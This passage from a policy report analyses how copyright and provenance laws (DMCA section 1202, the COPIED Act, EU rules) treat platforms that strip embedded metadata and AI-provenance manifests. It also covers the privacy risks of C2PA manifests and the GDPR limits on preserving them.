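| Sanction | Penalties under other laws | Loss of section 79 protection | Lawsuits by the FTC, states and owners of copyrightable works |

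Suppose a large platform receives the bridge picture with its metadata intact, labels the post correctly, and then serves a resized copy without the metadata. In China, this would probably not count as malicious removal, but the platform would have broken its separate duty to write its own information into the file. In India, the result would depend on whether a court found that the platform's encoder had "enabled" removal and that the ban protects another company's signal. Under the COPIED Act, the platform would probably be liable. It could argue that the visible label still gave users access to the information, but that argument would be only partial.

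If the platform instead replaced the original record with its own "AI-generated" tag, China's measures would apparently allow it. The COPIED Act probably wouldn't, because the original record would be lost. China's approach suits a government that mainly wants every AI picture labeled, while the US bill would do more for a photographer or investigator who needs to know where a file came from.

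## What happened when copyright law protected embedded information?

US copyright law has banned some removal of embedded information since 1998, but the ban has done little to stop platforms from stripping metadata. A photographer who sues has to prove that the service had reason to know the removal would help someone infringe copyright, and routine resizing is seldom enough to prove that. A second provision requires hosts to accommodate technical standards for identifying works, but it has had almost no effect because copyright owners and hosts never agreed on a standard.

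Both provisions come from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

### What the law protects

Section 1202 of title 17 of the US Code protects copyright management information (CMI). CMI includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, its terms of use, and numbers or links that lead to any of these. For some works it also includes the names of performers, writers and directors. CMI can be visible, like a credit printed beside a photograph, or hidden in a file's EXIF and IPTC fields.

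Section 1202's definition of protected information excludes personally identifying information about "a user of a work", meaning someone in the audience. If a music shop hides a customer's account number in each download, the section doesn't protect that number. It does protect a photographer's name, although that is also personal. In California's ban on stripping provenance data, by contrast, the "user" can be the photographer who uploads the picture. Anyone borrowing wording from either law needs to specify whose identity the wording refers to.

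CMI and AI provenance overlap only partly:

| Information in the file | Is it CMI? | Does it help show whether AI was used? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer's name | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Copyright notice or licence terms | Yes | No |
| Link to a stored manifest | Yes, if the manifest identifies the author, owner or terms | Yes |
| Statement that an AI model made the picture | Probably not | Yes |
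| List of edits | Probably not | Yes |
| Camera model and exposure settings | Usually not | Yes, if a trusted device signed them |

Section 1202 would do little or nothing to protect OpenAI's manifest on the picture of the collapsed bridge. The manifest names a tool rather than an author or owner, and the picture probably has no copyright to infringe.

### The two mental elements

Section 1202(b) sets two requirements for the defendant's state of mind. First, the defendant must have intentionally removed or altered copyright management information (CMI) without authority from the copyright owner or the law, or have distributed copies knowing that someone else had removed the CMI without authority. Second, the defendant must have known that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. In a civil case, having reasonable grounds to know this is enough.

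A picture editor whose magazine has licensed a photograph might delete its IPTC fields to make the page load faster. She meets the first test but probably not the second, because she has no reason to expect that anyone will use the picture without permission as a result. A T-shirt seller who crops out the photographer's credit and prints the picture without paying meets both.

GovInfo's official text of *Title 17* also bans providing false copyright management information (CMI), but only if the person does so knowingly and intends to aid or hide infringement.

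A defendant who loses can owe statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, which the owner can choose instead of proving an actual loss (Truskowski, 2022). If a court counted each picture as a violation, removing the embedded information from 10,000 photographs would cost between $25 million and $250 million. A large platform may process that many in minutes, so a judge has good reason to hesitate before reading the section broadly.

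Few people used section 1202 for most of its history. *Section 1202(B) and AI* (Crusey, 2025) attributes the recent increase in claims to lawsuits against developers of generative AI. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) summarises the section as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its CMI too. If courts read it that way, anyone who copied a photograph with a credit in its metadata would already have to preserve that credit. The leading case on metadata shows that courts are far from reading it that way.

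### *Stevens v. CoreLogic*

Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for estate agents and kept the copyright in their pictures. The agents uploaded the pictures to databases of homes for sale, using software made by CoreLogic. Judge Berzon (2018) writes in *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc* that the software saved a smaller copy of each picture and deleted the original. It relied on ready-made code libraries that could not read or write EXIF data, so the smaller copy had no metadata, though visible watermarks survived.

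The same default loss happens on social platforms, and the court knew how common it was. Berzon cites a 2015 test in which seven of 15 social media sites, including Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, failed to preserve EXIF data. She also notes that some image libraries, such as ImageMagick, do copy it.

The photographers sued in May 2014. Within a few months CoreLogic had changed its software to copy EXIF data into the smaller pictures, although testing and installing the new version everywhere took several more months. The photographers maintained that IPTC data was still disappearing. Suing therefore got them part of what they wanted long before any judge ruled, and the speed of the change suggests that the original loss was an oversight rather than a hard engineering problem.

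They did worse in court. They mainly argued that metadata helps people recognise stolen photographs, so removing it helps thieves go undetected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, answered that this is true whenever anyone removes CMI. If it were enough, the second mental test would add nothing to the first. An owner must therefore show that the defendant was aware of the probable effect of its actions, for example because of an established pattern of infringement. *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc.*, as later amended, adds that reasonable grounds to be aware are also enough. The evidence must show that a future infringement is likely, but not that one is certain or has already happened.

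Stevens and Vandel had almost nothing of this kind:

- Neither gave evidence of ever having used metadata to prevent or detect infringement.
- Vandel knew of two unauthorised uses of his pictures. Both times the estate agent who had commissioned the photographs told him.
- Stevens hadn't realised that anyone could read metadata from a picture on a website.
- They couldn't identify any infringement that the missing metadata had caused or hidden.
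- CoreLogic had received only one takedown notice from a property photographer, and nothing connected it with metadata.

The court also pointed out that someone who wants to use a photograph undetected can delete the metadata themselves. It upheld the judgment for CoreLogic in June 2018, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2019.

The court's reading of the statute is hard to fault. The head of the US Copyright Office had told Congress in 1997 that the provisions "do not apply to those who act innocently". But photographers have difficulty getting the evidence the court wanted when services routinely strip metadata. Stevens testified that he didn't think you could get metadata from a property listing, and given what CoreLogic's software did to the pictures, he was largely right. Metadata that rarely survives won't help catch many infringers, and the court then treated this lack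 of practical use as a reason the removal didn't matter.

### What a photographer would have to prove against a platform

Suppose a photographer posts a picture on Instagram with her name and a link to her licence terms in its IPTC metadata, and Instagram serves a copy without either. To win under section 1202(b)(1), she must prove four things.

1. **The file contained CMI when it arrived.** This is easy if she kept the file she uploaded.

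2. **The platform removed it intentionally.** *Stevens* left this point undecided. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (1999), an early case about thumbnails in an image search engine, a trial judge thought the lost information might be merely an unintended side effect of the software. That excuse is weaker for a company that has known for years what its encoder does.

3. **She hadn't authorised the removal.** Platforms' terms usually include a broad licence to copy and modify what people upload, and the platform would argue that this covers leaving out metadata. *Stevens* didn't decide a similar question about implied permission.

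4. **The platform had reason to know that infringement was likely to follow.** She might have records showing that she finds unlicensed copies by searching for her metadata, and that she told the platform so. Without something like that, she loses for the same reason Stevens and Vandel did.

A photographer may have better evidence today than in 2014, because Google Images has used IPTC fields since 2020 to mark pictures as available to license. This proves that losing the metadata is costly, but not that a particular platform's encoder makes theft likely.

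The law works better against people who remove a credit to use the picture. The court in *Stevens* contrasted CoreLogic with the defendant in *Murphy v. Millennium Radio* (2011), which cropped a photographer's name from the edge of a scanned picture and posted the rest online. Someone in *Murphy* chose to remove the credit from that picture, but most lost metadata is stripped routinely, without anyone making a decision about a particular picture.

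### Later rulings on intent, injury and new works

Two other appeals courts have since interpreted the second mental-state test. In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), the news site BuzzFeed published a freelancer's photograph without permission and credited somebody else. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the hidden infringement could be BuzzFeed's own, so the photographer didn't have to show that the missing credit would lead other people to infringe. The ruling helps photographers against publishers that use their pictures without permission, but much less against platforms that have their permission to display them.

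*Victor Elias Photography v. Ice Portal* (2022) involved a company more like a CDN. Ice Portal prepared hotels' photographs for travel booking sites, and its software dropped metadata when it made the versions those sites needed. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and two neighbouring states, followed *Stevens* and ruled for the company. A delivery business can therefore routinely strip credits from other people's pictures without being liable, unless the owner can connect the stripping to likely infringement.

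The newest appellate ruling, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), concerns AI training. Programmers had published code on GitHub under licences that require anyone who copies it to include the author's name and copyright notice. They sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI because Copilot, a coding tool trained on public GitHub projects, sometimes produced what they called "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without the notices. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of this claim on September 16, in an opinion by Judge Miller.

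The programmers did win on one issue. The court found that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, which was enough to let them bring the case. Someone who complains about stripped information therefore may not have to wait for a stripped copy to harm them before suing, though they still have to meet every other part of the test.

The plaintiffs lost on the meaning of "remove". The court reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never contained CMI, rather than taking CMI out of copies of existing works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2025), explained before this ruling that courts in several parts of the country had already adopted an "identicality rule", under which section 1202 applies when someone takes CMI off an existing work but not when a new work lacks it. EFF filed a brief in the case, and Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive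 New Copyright Claim*, welcomes the result as stopping an attempt to stretch a narrow provision.

A platform could use this reasoning to defend an encoder that writes new files without metadata. The defense should fail for an ordinary resized photograph, because the smaller picture is a copy of the same work, and *Stevens* describes CoreLogic's process as saving "a copy". But if a platform used AI to redraw a picture, the defense would be much stronger.

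The programmers also argued that the companies violated the section through how they handled the code used as training input. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers hadn't properly raised it. The question remains open, and it is closer to platform stripping because the information was definitely in the original file. The ruling could still change. Unless the programmers asked for a rehearing, the usual deadline for taking the case to the Supreme Court is December 15, 2026.

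### The excuse for broadcasters

Section 1202(e) is one of two provisions in the DMCA that come close to requiring services to pass on embedded information. In limited circumstances, it exempts broadcast stations, cable systems and the companies that supply their programmes from liability under section 1202(b). This exemption makes sense only if Congress thought that a transmitter might otherwise be liable for losing copyright management information (CMI) in its normal operations.

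For analogue transmissions, the station has to show that avoiding the loss isn't technically feasible or would cause it undue financial hardship, and it must not have intended to aid infringement. For example, a television station that shrinks a film's closing credits until nobody can read them could face a claim under the main rule if it had reasonable grounds to know that this might help someone infringe. The excuse protects the station if its equipment left no affordable way to keep the credits legible and it didn't intend to aid infringement.

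The digital rules depend on standards instead. Once broadcasters and copyright owners agree on where CMI should go in a digital signal, a station isn't liable for losing information that someone else put in the wrong place. Until they agree, a station is excused if carrying the information would visibly or audibly degrade the signal or conflict with a government regulation or certain industry standards. Again, the station must not intend to aid infringement.

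The excuse does not cover a social platform or a CDN acting as such. Congress wrote it in 1998 for the kinds of transmitters it knew, and services that resize pictures have had to rely on the intent tests. The digital version is still a good model for provenance because it divides the work sensibly. The person who attaches the information has to follow the standard, and the carrier is responsible only for information that follows it. Under a similar rule, a platform would not have to search every unknown field in a file for possible provenance signals.

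### Why "standard technical measures" never arrived

The other provision, section 512(i), looks much stronger. Section 512 shields hosts from damages for their users' copyright infringements if the hosts meet several conditions. One is that the host accommodates, and doesn't interfere with, "standard technical measures" that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. This condition has no test of intent, so a host that wiped a qualifying signal from its users' files would risk losing its protection even if it had innocent reasons.

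The difficulty is in the definition. A measure qualifies only if:

- copyright owners and service providers developed it by broad consensus, in an open, fair and voluntary process across several industries;
- anyone can get it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms; and
- it doesn't impose substantial costs on service providers or substantial burdens on their systems.

In its 2020 report on section 512, the US Copyright Office found that no standard technical measures had emerged in the two decades since the law passed. The Office returned to the subject in 2022 at the request of two senators, and hosts still had no agreed measure to accommodate.

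Incentives explain much of this. A measure needs the consensus of service providers, but reaching consensus adds a condition to their legal protection. A host that doesn't want the condition can stay out of the process. The section also doesn't name anyone to convene the talks or to declare that a measure qualifies. Copyright owners also had reason to lose interest in a public standard, because large platforms built private matching systems, such as YouTube's Content ID, that gave the biggest owners much of what they wanted.

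One dispute over deleted metadata did come close to trial. CafePress, a company that prints users' pictures on mugs and shirts, deleted metadata from photographs at upload. In *Gardner v. CafePress* (2014), a federal trial judge in California refused to rule for the company before trial, because the deletion might count as interfering with a standard technical measure. But even after such a ruling, every later photographer has to prove the three conditions again, with expert witnesses, against a company that says it never agreed to any standard.

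In 2022 Senators Thom Tillis and Patrick Leahy introduced the SMART Copyright Act, which would have removed the platforms' veto by letting the Copyright Office designate technical measures itself. Opponents thought it could lead to government-mandated upload filters, and it didn't pass.

Section 512(i) may now matter even less. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that in March the Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that service providers aren't liable for their users' infringements unless they engage in conscious, culpable conduct. Hosts that face less liability have less reason to meet the conditions for protection from it.

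C2PA is arguably a better candidate for a standard technical measure than anything copyright owners had before. Publishers and platforms both help write it, and image services already use it at modest cost. A photographer could argue that a manifest with her name in it now qualifies. She would still have to show that copyright owners and service providers broadly agreed on it for identifying works, even though its main purpose is to record how media was made.

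### The treaty and the European rules

The American intent test came from the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996. The treaty's first draft would have made it unlawful to knowingly remove "electronic rights management information" without authority, whatever the consequences. According to *Stevens*, delegates asked for a connection with infringement, and the final Article 12 requires that a person know the removal will aid or conceal an infringement or, for civil remedies, have reasonable grounds to know it.

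So in 1996 governments considered something close to a plain ban on knowing removal, and they narrowed it. But they were deciding how far to protect copyright, and the treaty sets a minimum. It doesn't stop a country from banning removal for other reasons.

The European Union copied the structure in Article 7 of its 2001 copyright directive. Member states must provide legal protection against anyone who knowingly removes the information without authority and knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that doing so aids or conceals infringement. The directive covers only information "provided by rightholders", such as a news agency's credit line. It generally doesn't cover an AI company's statement that its model made a picture, because the company is not acting as the owner of a right in that picture.

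Section 95c of Germany's Copyright Act forbids removal by someone who knowingly acts without authority, if they know or must know from the circumstances that they are causing, enabling, easing or disguising an infringement. A German photographer who sued a platform over its encoder would therefore face much the same question as Stevens and Vandel. The phrase "must know from the circumstances" gives a court some room to hold a large platform to a higher standard, since the platform can hardly be unaware that people copy pictures from it. European law has no equivalent of the $2,500 minimum, so a court can order a platform to change its software without triggering enormous damages.

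### Which lessons apply to AI provenance

Section 1202's intent requirement is the clearest warning for provenance laws. Liability depends on what the remover expected other people to do afterwards, and a company that strips every file in the same way can truthfully say it had no expectations about any of them. A provenance law that banned removal only when it would help someone deceive the public would fail for the same reason. The word "knowingly" in California's ban is a lesser obstacle because it applies only to the stripping itself. The COPIED Act's rule for large platforms has no mental-state requirement.

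If a law drops the intent test, its penalties should change too. Damages of $2,500 or more per picture are acceptable against someone who meant to hide a theft, but they would ruin a company that had merely misconfigured an encoder. A law that covers innocent stripping should start with an order to fix the software and a modest fine. Otherwise, judges will look for ways to narrow it, as they did with section 1202.

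Section 512(i) lets the companies that a standard would bind prevent that standard from existing. California largely avoids this problem because its ban relies on specifications that are already widely adopted, so a platform can't escape the ban merely by declining to agree. An official list of recognised formats, published by a regulator, would settle most disputes about which ones count.

Copyright law and a provenance law should treat consent differently. Copyright owners can waive their rights, so it makes sense that they can authorise a platform to remove CMI. The same rule would defeat the purpose of a provenance law, because the person who uploads the bridge picture may be the one trying to pass it off as a photograph. And if a clause in the terms of service counted as permission to strip the manifest, platforms would add one.

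The court's remark in *Stevens* that a thief can delete the metadata himself also applies less to AI pictures. Someone who steals a photograph usually knows it isn't theirs, but many people who share an AI picture have no reason to remove its provenance record.

Copyright law can rely on people who have a reason to sue, and provenance law can't easily do the same. Stevens and Vandel knew their pictures, had the originals and could hope for damages. Someone fooled by the bridge picture has no original to compare it with and can't tell which of four or five services dropped the manifest. A public authority would therefore have to bring most of the cases, and it would need to test how services handle files instead of waiting for complaints.

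## Does keeping provenance expose the people who make and share media?

Keeping provenance can expose people, because a record of how someone made a picture may also show who they are and where they were. Under the C2PA standard, a service can remove most of the dangerous fields and still keep the statement about AI use, but it can't remove every field that could identify someone. A duty to preserve whole manifests would therefore put some people at risk.

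### What ordinary metadata has given away

Stripping metadata has protected many people who didn't know their files contained private information. A phone can record its location to within a few metres in every photograph. Many cameras also record a serial number, which links pictures posted under different names to one device and, through a sales or repair record, to its owner. The author field may contain a name that the owner typed in years earlier and forgot.

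In late 2012, police in Belize wanted to question the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee about the killing of a neighbour. He went into hiding, and journalists from *Vice* travelled with him. On December 3 *Vice* published a photograph of him that still contained the coordinates an iPhone had recorded, and readers worked out that he was near Río Dulce in Guatemala. McAfee first claimed to have faked the coordinates, then admitted where he was. Guatemalan police arrested him two days after the photograph appeared. Professional journalists overlooked the location data even while travelling with a fugitive, so most people posting holiday pictures will overlook it too.

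Stripping is a crude protection, though. It hides the coordinates from other users but not from the platform, which receives the original file, and it doesn't protect someone who emails the file directly. It also removes harmless fields.

### What a manifest can reveal without a name

Anyone can edit an EXIF field, so McAfee could claim he had faked the coordinates. A signed manifest would have made that claim much harder to believe.

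The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by a nonprofit research group, describes the data a manifest can hold, including latitude, longitude and altitude, the camera and lens, a 3D map of the scene, and the address of a digital wallet. In January 2024, C2PA removed its own fields for identifying people. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), now maintains an optional extension for adding them, but a manifest without it can still reveal who made the media.

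The least obvious risk comes from the signing certificate. If a phone signs every photograph with the same key, anyone can tell that they came from the same phone. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that someone could identify who runs an anonymous account by matching a picture posted there with one posted under a real name.

Timestamps show when somebody took or edited a picture, often to the second, and an employer can compare them with a shift rota. The edit history may mark the area that somebody changed, and the manifest may also contain a thumbnail of the original. If a photographer blurs a witness's face, the thumbnail may still show the face unblurred.

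Each manifest also has a unique identifier. If a company gives every recipient of a confidential picture a separately signed copy, it can use the identifier in a leaked copy to tell which recipient had it. A link to a stored manifest may lead to details that are no longer in the file, and may also let the repository's owner track viewers.

An election specialist who tested C2PA on an observation mission told the World Privacy Forum that wider adoption would increase "the threat of persecution through metadata". The Forum's account of what the files can contain is still current, but some of its criticisms of weak oversight may be out of date because it finished its technical research in May 2025, before C2PA's programme for testing products was under way.

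### WITNESS's filmmaker

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026, examines these dangers through hypothetical cases. There are seven, and about thirty experts reviewed the work, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). One case, which Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes at length, concerns a documentary filmmaker:

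1. Her distributors require production software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country.
2. By default, the software uses the CAWG extension to attach her account details to every file she exports. The switch to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened.
3. While finishing a film, she happens to record a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition.
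4. She exports the clip and sends it, anonymously as she thinks, to a press freedom organisation abroad. Her name is in the file.

She hasn't used AI, and the software is at fault, not any intermediary. In its guidance, C2PA tells developers to get creators' clear consent before collecting provenance data, but the World Privacy Forum notes that the people who write the specifications can't control how companies use them.

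If the organisation then posts the clip without noticing the name, a large platform today would probably strip the name by accident, but under a duty to preserve everything it would publish it. Even California's ban might stop the platform from removing the name, because the ban covers digital signatures and a CAWG identity record typically has its own signature.

WITNESS also worries that a state could make journalists register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials, which would require no change to the C2PA specifications. It thinks the more likely danger in the near term is a well-meaning regulator who mandates credentials without understanding what they reveal. A preservation duty doesn't require anyone to attach a name, but it would strengthen an identity requirement because the name would stay attached through every repost.

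WITNESS nevertheless supports provenance rules. Jacobo Castellanos, the study's lead author, called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" at the launch, which WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* describes. The group wants safeguards built into the rules. In WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency*, its response to the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, it asked for three:

- no personally identifiable information in marks or provenance records by default;
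- as little user data as possible where some is strictly necessary, with proper protection for it;
- control of that data by the responsible data controllers and rights-holders, without broad exposure or a central store.

WITNESS went further in its comments on the Code's second draft, asking that AI companies that sign the Code retain existing system data, such as the tools used and the order of edits, and add their own marks to the chain. The companies could remove personal information if the person concerned asked, or if the record didn't need it. So one of the main critics of C2PA's privacy risks favours mandatory preservation, at least by AI companies, if it covers the right data.

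### Keeping system data and deleting personal data

Software can easily separate the two kinds of data when the fields are standard, because it can recognise GPS coordinates or an author's name by the label. Free text is harder to sort, and C2PA lets any company create its own kinds of assertion, which other companies' software may not understand. It is safer to keep only the fields on an approved list. This will lose some harmless information, but deleting only the fields on a list of dangerous ones will miss new dangerous fields that aren't yet on the list.

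A service can't simply delete a line from a signed manifest without breaking it, so C2PA provides a procedure called redaction.

### How redaction works

Redaction is possible because a manifest's signature covers the claim, and the claim contains a hash of each assertion instead of the assertion itself. Software can take out an assertion without touching the signed part. Suppose a platform wants to remove the location from a photograph. Under version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA has it do the following:

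1. The platform's software makes the photograph an ingredient of a new manifest.
2. It deletes the assertion containing the location from the old manifest, or keeps the assertion's label and replaces the contents with zeros.
3. It lists the missing assertion in the new claim. It should also record a "redacted" action. Sample code in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0*, the documentation for a C2PA software library, gives the presence of personally identifiable information as the reason.
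4. It signs the new manifest.
5. A checking tool later finds the gap, sees that the new manifest declares it, and accepts the old signature. If any of the supposedly redacted content is still there, the tool rejects the claim.

Software must not redact the list of actions or the hard binding. Redaction also applies only to assertions, so the old signature, its certificate and any timestamp attached to the signature stay. If an editing program writes somebody's name in a note about an edit, the name is in the list of actions and no later service may redact it.

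Redaction removes a whole assertion at a time. If one assertion holds both the location and the camera model, a platform that wants to hide only the location has to remove the assertion and write a new one with just the model. Viewers then have to trust the platform about the model, because the camera's signature no longer covers it.

The new manifest also shows what kind of information was removed. This is rarely dangerous for a location, but if someone removed an identity, a hostile government can infer that the identity was once recorded and that a complete copy may be worth looking for. Such a copy could well be in a manifest repository. If the picture has a watermark that leads there, a service that tries to recover "lost" provenance could restore the details that another service removed. Any duty to recover manifests would therefore need an exception for redacted ones.

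When redaction can't remove the dangerous information, a service can discard the old manifest and sign a new one with only the safe facts, as IPTC advises news publishers to do. Viewers then lose the original signature, but a preservation law that prohibited replacing the manifest would leave some people with no safe way to publish.

### Certificates that don't identify the signer

Google has tried to solve the certificate problem on its Pixel 10 phones. Lynch and Hanna describe a system in which the phone uses each key and certificate for only one image, so nobody can link two pictures by comparing keys. Google's servers check that a request comes from a genuine phone and app without requiring a user account, and they don't log IP addresses that could tie a certificate to a user.

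One account concludes that not even Google can use the credentials to link a person's images. Paquin (2026) is more cautious in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, because a company that issues a certificate can always recognise it later. Both accounts can be right. Strangers can't link the images because the keys are different, but protection from Google depends partly on what Google chooses not to record, and a government could order it to start recording that information.

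Paquin compares four methods:

| Method | Can strangers link two pictures? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does it work with current C2PA tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made certificate under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes, but viewers have to get the certificate separately |
| New certificate for every picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures, which reveal only selected facts about the signer | No | No | No |
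| Zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a valid certificate exists without revealing it | No | No | Only after changes to the checking tools |

He has built prototypes of the last two. The zero-knowledge method looks more practical, because cameras could keep signing as they do now and software could hide the certificate afterwards. A photographer for a news agency could prove that a trusted member of the agency's network took a picture, and even the agency couldn't work out which member. This matters if a court might order the agency to name its source.

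More simply, an agency could sign all its photographers' work with one shared certificate. That would hide each photographer's identity from the public, though perhaps not from the agency, but a stolen key would cast doubt on all the photographers' pictures.

A platform has little control over this exposure, since it receives whatever certificate the camera used. Preserving the provenance data in a Pixel 10 photograph is much safer for the photographer than preserving it in one from a device that reuses its key.

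### Asking the uploader

A platform could show people what information their file contains and let them decide what to keep. Some, such as photographers who want credit, would keep their names. A human rights investigator may want to keep the exact coordinates as evidence.

Giving uploaders a choice works badly if the default is wrong. The filmmaker technically had a choice, but it was in a panel she never opened. The uploader also may not be the person at risk, as when a news site uploads a file that names its source. And the choice may not be entirely voluntary. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the danger that price discrimination will shut out creators whose privacy concerns keep them from using the tools consistently.

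A platform can remove names and locations by default and offer uploaders a clear option to keep them. Uploaders shouldn't get to choose whether the statement about AI use is kept, since they may be trying to deceive people.

### One manifest, field by field

Suppose an engineer photographs cracks in a bridge that her employer has declared safe. She blurs a colleague's face with an AI editing tool and posts the picture under a pseudonym. The phone and the editing app have both added provenance manifests to the picture.

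| Field | What the platform should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that a camera took the picture | Keep | It supports her evidence and identifies nobody |
| Statement that AI changed one area | Keep | Viewers need it, and C2PA doesn't allow its redaction |
| Hash of the original | Keep | C2PA doesn't allow its redaction, though an employer who obtained her original file could use the hash to confirm a match |
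| Phone model and editing app | Keep unless she objects | Many people own the same phone, but perhaps only one person at her workplace |
| Serial number | Remove | It identifies the device and tells viewers nothing useful |
| GPS coordinates | Remove unless she chooses to keep them | They would show which bridge it is, and also where she stood |
| Date and time | Keep the date and let her decide about the time | The date helps expose old pictures posted as new |
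| Her name | Remove unless she chooses to keep it | She may want credit for other pictures, but not this one |
| Preview of the original | Remove | It shows her colleague's face |
| Depth map | Remove unless she chooses to keep it | It helps prove she didn't photograph a screen, but may retain the shape of the blurred face |
| Signing certificate | Keep if the phone uses a new one for each picture | A reused certificate connects the picture to her others |
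| Link to a stored manifest | Keep only if the stored copy has the same redactions | Otherwise one click undoes them |

The platform can't follow every row by redaction alone. For example, redaction can't shorten a signed time to a date or remove a reused certificate. In those cases, the platform would have to replace the phone's manifest with a new one.

Several "system" fields can also identify her in combination. Suppose 40 employees have access to the bridge. The timestamp is 7:42 a.m., when four of them were on shift, and only one of the four owns the phone model recorded in the file. Neither field names her, but the platform can't know the rota, so only she can judge this risk. She therefore needs to be able to remove fields that would be harmless in most pictures.

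Letting uploaders remove evidence that a photograph is genuine does the public little harm, because they mainly make it harder for themselves to prove that it is real. But removing a statement that the photograph was edited with AI could mislead everyone else. A law could therefore require platforms to keep the AI statement and let uploaders remove most of the rest. The date is a difficult exception, because someone could remove it to pass off an old photograph as recent.

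AI-generated pictures are usually simpler to handle. For the picture of the collapsed bridge, the platform can keep the generator's name and the statement that AI made the image. It should remove the user's prompt and any reference photos by default, since people type private details into prompts and may upload photos of their friends.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about anyone who could reasonably be identified. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that whether coded data is personal can depend on whether the company holding it can connect it to someone. A platform can connect a manifest to the account that uploaded it, so even a manifest that records only that ChatGPT made a picture is probably personal data for the platform, whatever a statute calls it.

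The GDPR limits what a platform can do with such data but doesn't forbid keeping it. Under the principle of data minimisation, the data must be relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. If the purpose is to show whether someone used AI, a phone's serial number is unnecessary.

Article 25 requires protection by default. In particular, a company's default settings mustn't make personal data available to an indefinite number of people without some action by the person concerned. A platform that published every uploader's coordinates unless they objected would very likely break this rule. Article 25 is thus a good legal reason to strip locations, but a poor one to strip the AI statement, which doesn't reveal who the uploader is.

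A company also needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as a legal obligation to use it. In a 2023 case about the lorry maker Scania, the Court accepted that an EU rule could oblige manufacturers to share vehicle identification numbers with independent repairers and parts dealers, even where those numbers were personal data. A statutory duty to preserve provenance could also provide such a basis if it served a public interest and was proportionate. The EU's encouragement to platforms can't provide it because it is non-binding.

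When a company processes data because a law requires it, people lose the right to object and largely lose the right to have that data erased. Lawmakers could easily overlook this effect. A law to preserve "all provenance data" would weaken the engineer's rights over her name and location, while a law covering only the AI statement and a few technical fields would not affect those rights.

WITNESS doesn't think the GDPR is enough by itself, because people disagree about which parts of signed metadata are personal and companies will therefore classify the same fields differently. It also expects other countries to copy the EU's Code, including countries with no equivalent privacy law. Both are good reasons to name the fields in the provenance rule itself.

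### What *Russmedia* adds

The *Russmedia* case began when someone used a Romanian marketplace to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia, which ran the site, took the advertisement down within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a data controller for the advertisement, jointly with the person who posted it. The Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms, which let the company copy, change and distribute users' content for its own purposes. It held that a marketplace in this position must:

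- identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them;
- check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes, and if not, refuse publication unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies; and
- take security measures to stop other sites from unlawfully copying such advertisements.

The Court also held that the EU's protection for hosts doesn't excuse a breach of these duties.

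Social platforms often have similar terms, so a court might well treat them as controllers of the manifests they republish. This is uncertain because the ruling concerned a marketplace that published advertisements. Sensitive data includes information about health, religion and political opinions, and the Court has interpreted it to include facts that reveal these indirectly, so the coordinates of a clinic or a mosque could qualify. A platform that passed them on could breach the GDPR, and a vague instruction to preserve provenance would be a weak defence.

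The requirement to prevent copying concerns sensitive data, so a platform can largely avoid conflict with it by removing the personal fields from a manifest before preserving the rest in every copy. A manifest that contains only the AI statement and the name of a tool will seldom reveal anything sensitive.

A preservation duty could fit EU law if it:

1. listed the fields that platforms must keep, starting with the statement about AI use;
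2. required platforms to remove names, locations, serial numbers and revealing previews by default, while letting people keep their own;
3. let a platform replace a whole manifest when redaction can't protect someone, as long as the new one repeats the AI statement;
4. applied the same removals to stored copies and to any manifest that a platform recovers; and
5. prohibited platforms from requiring a verified name in the manifest as a condition of publication.

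## Should the duty reach private messaging, delivery networks and small services?

A preservation duty best fits services that change files and then show them to the public. It fits private messaging much less well, and volunteers who run their own servers can probably comply with only a light version of it. Content delivery networks are a difficult case because they change files on someone else's instructions.

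How much a law can fairly require of a service depends on whether the service alters files, whether it can read them, and how many people it reaches. A service that never alters files already complies with a ban on stripping provenance signals. A service that can't read files can't label them on its servers or search for lost manifests. The more people a service reaches, the more viewers benefit from each signal it keeps.

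| Service | Does it alter the file? | Can the company read the file? | Who receives it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted private chat | Usually, on the sender's phone | No | People the sender chose |
| WhatsApp Channels | Usually | Yes | Anyone who follows the channel |
| Social platform | Yes | Yes | Potentially everyone |
| CDN that only stores copies | No | Usually | Visitors to the customer's site |
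| CDN that also resizes images | Yes, if the customer turns this on | Yes | Visitors to the customer's site |
| Broadband provider | No | Rarely | Its subscriber |
| Small volunteer-run server | Often | Usually | Its members, and sometimes other servers |

### Encrypted messaging

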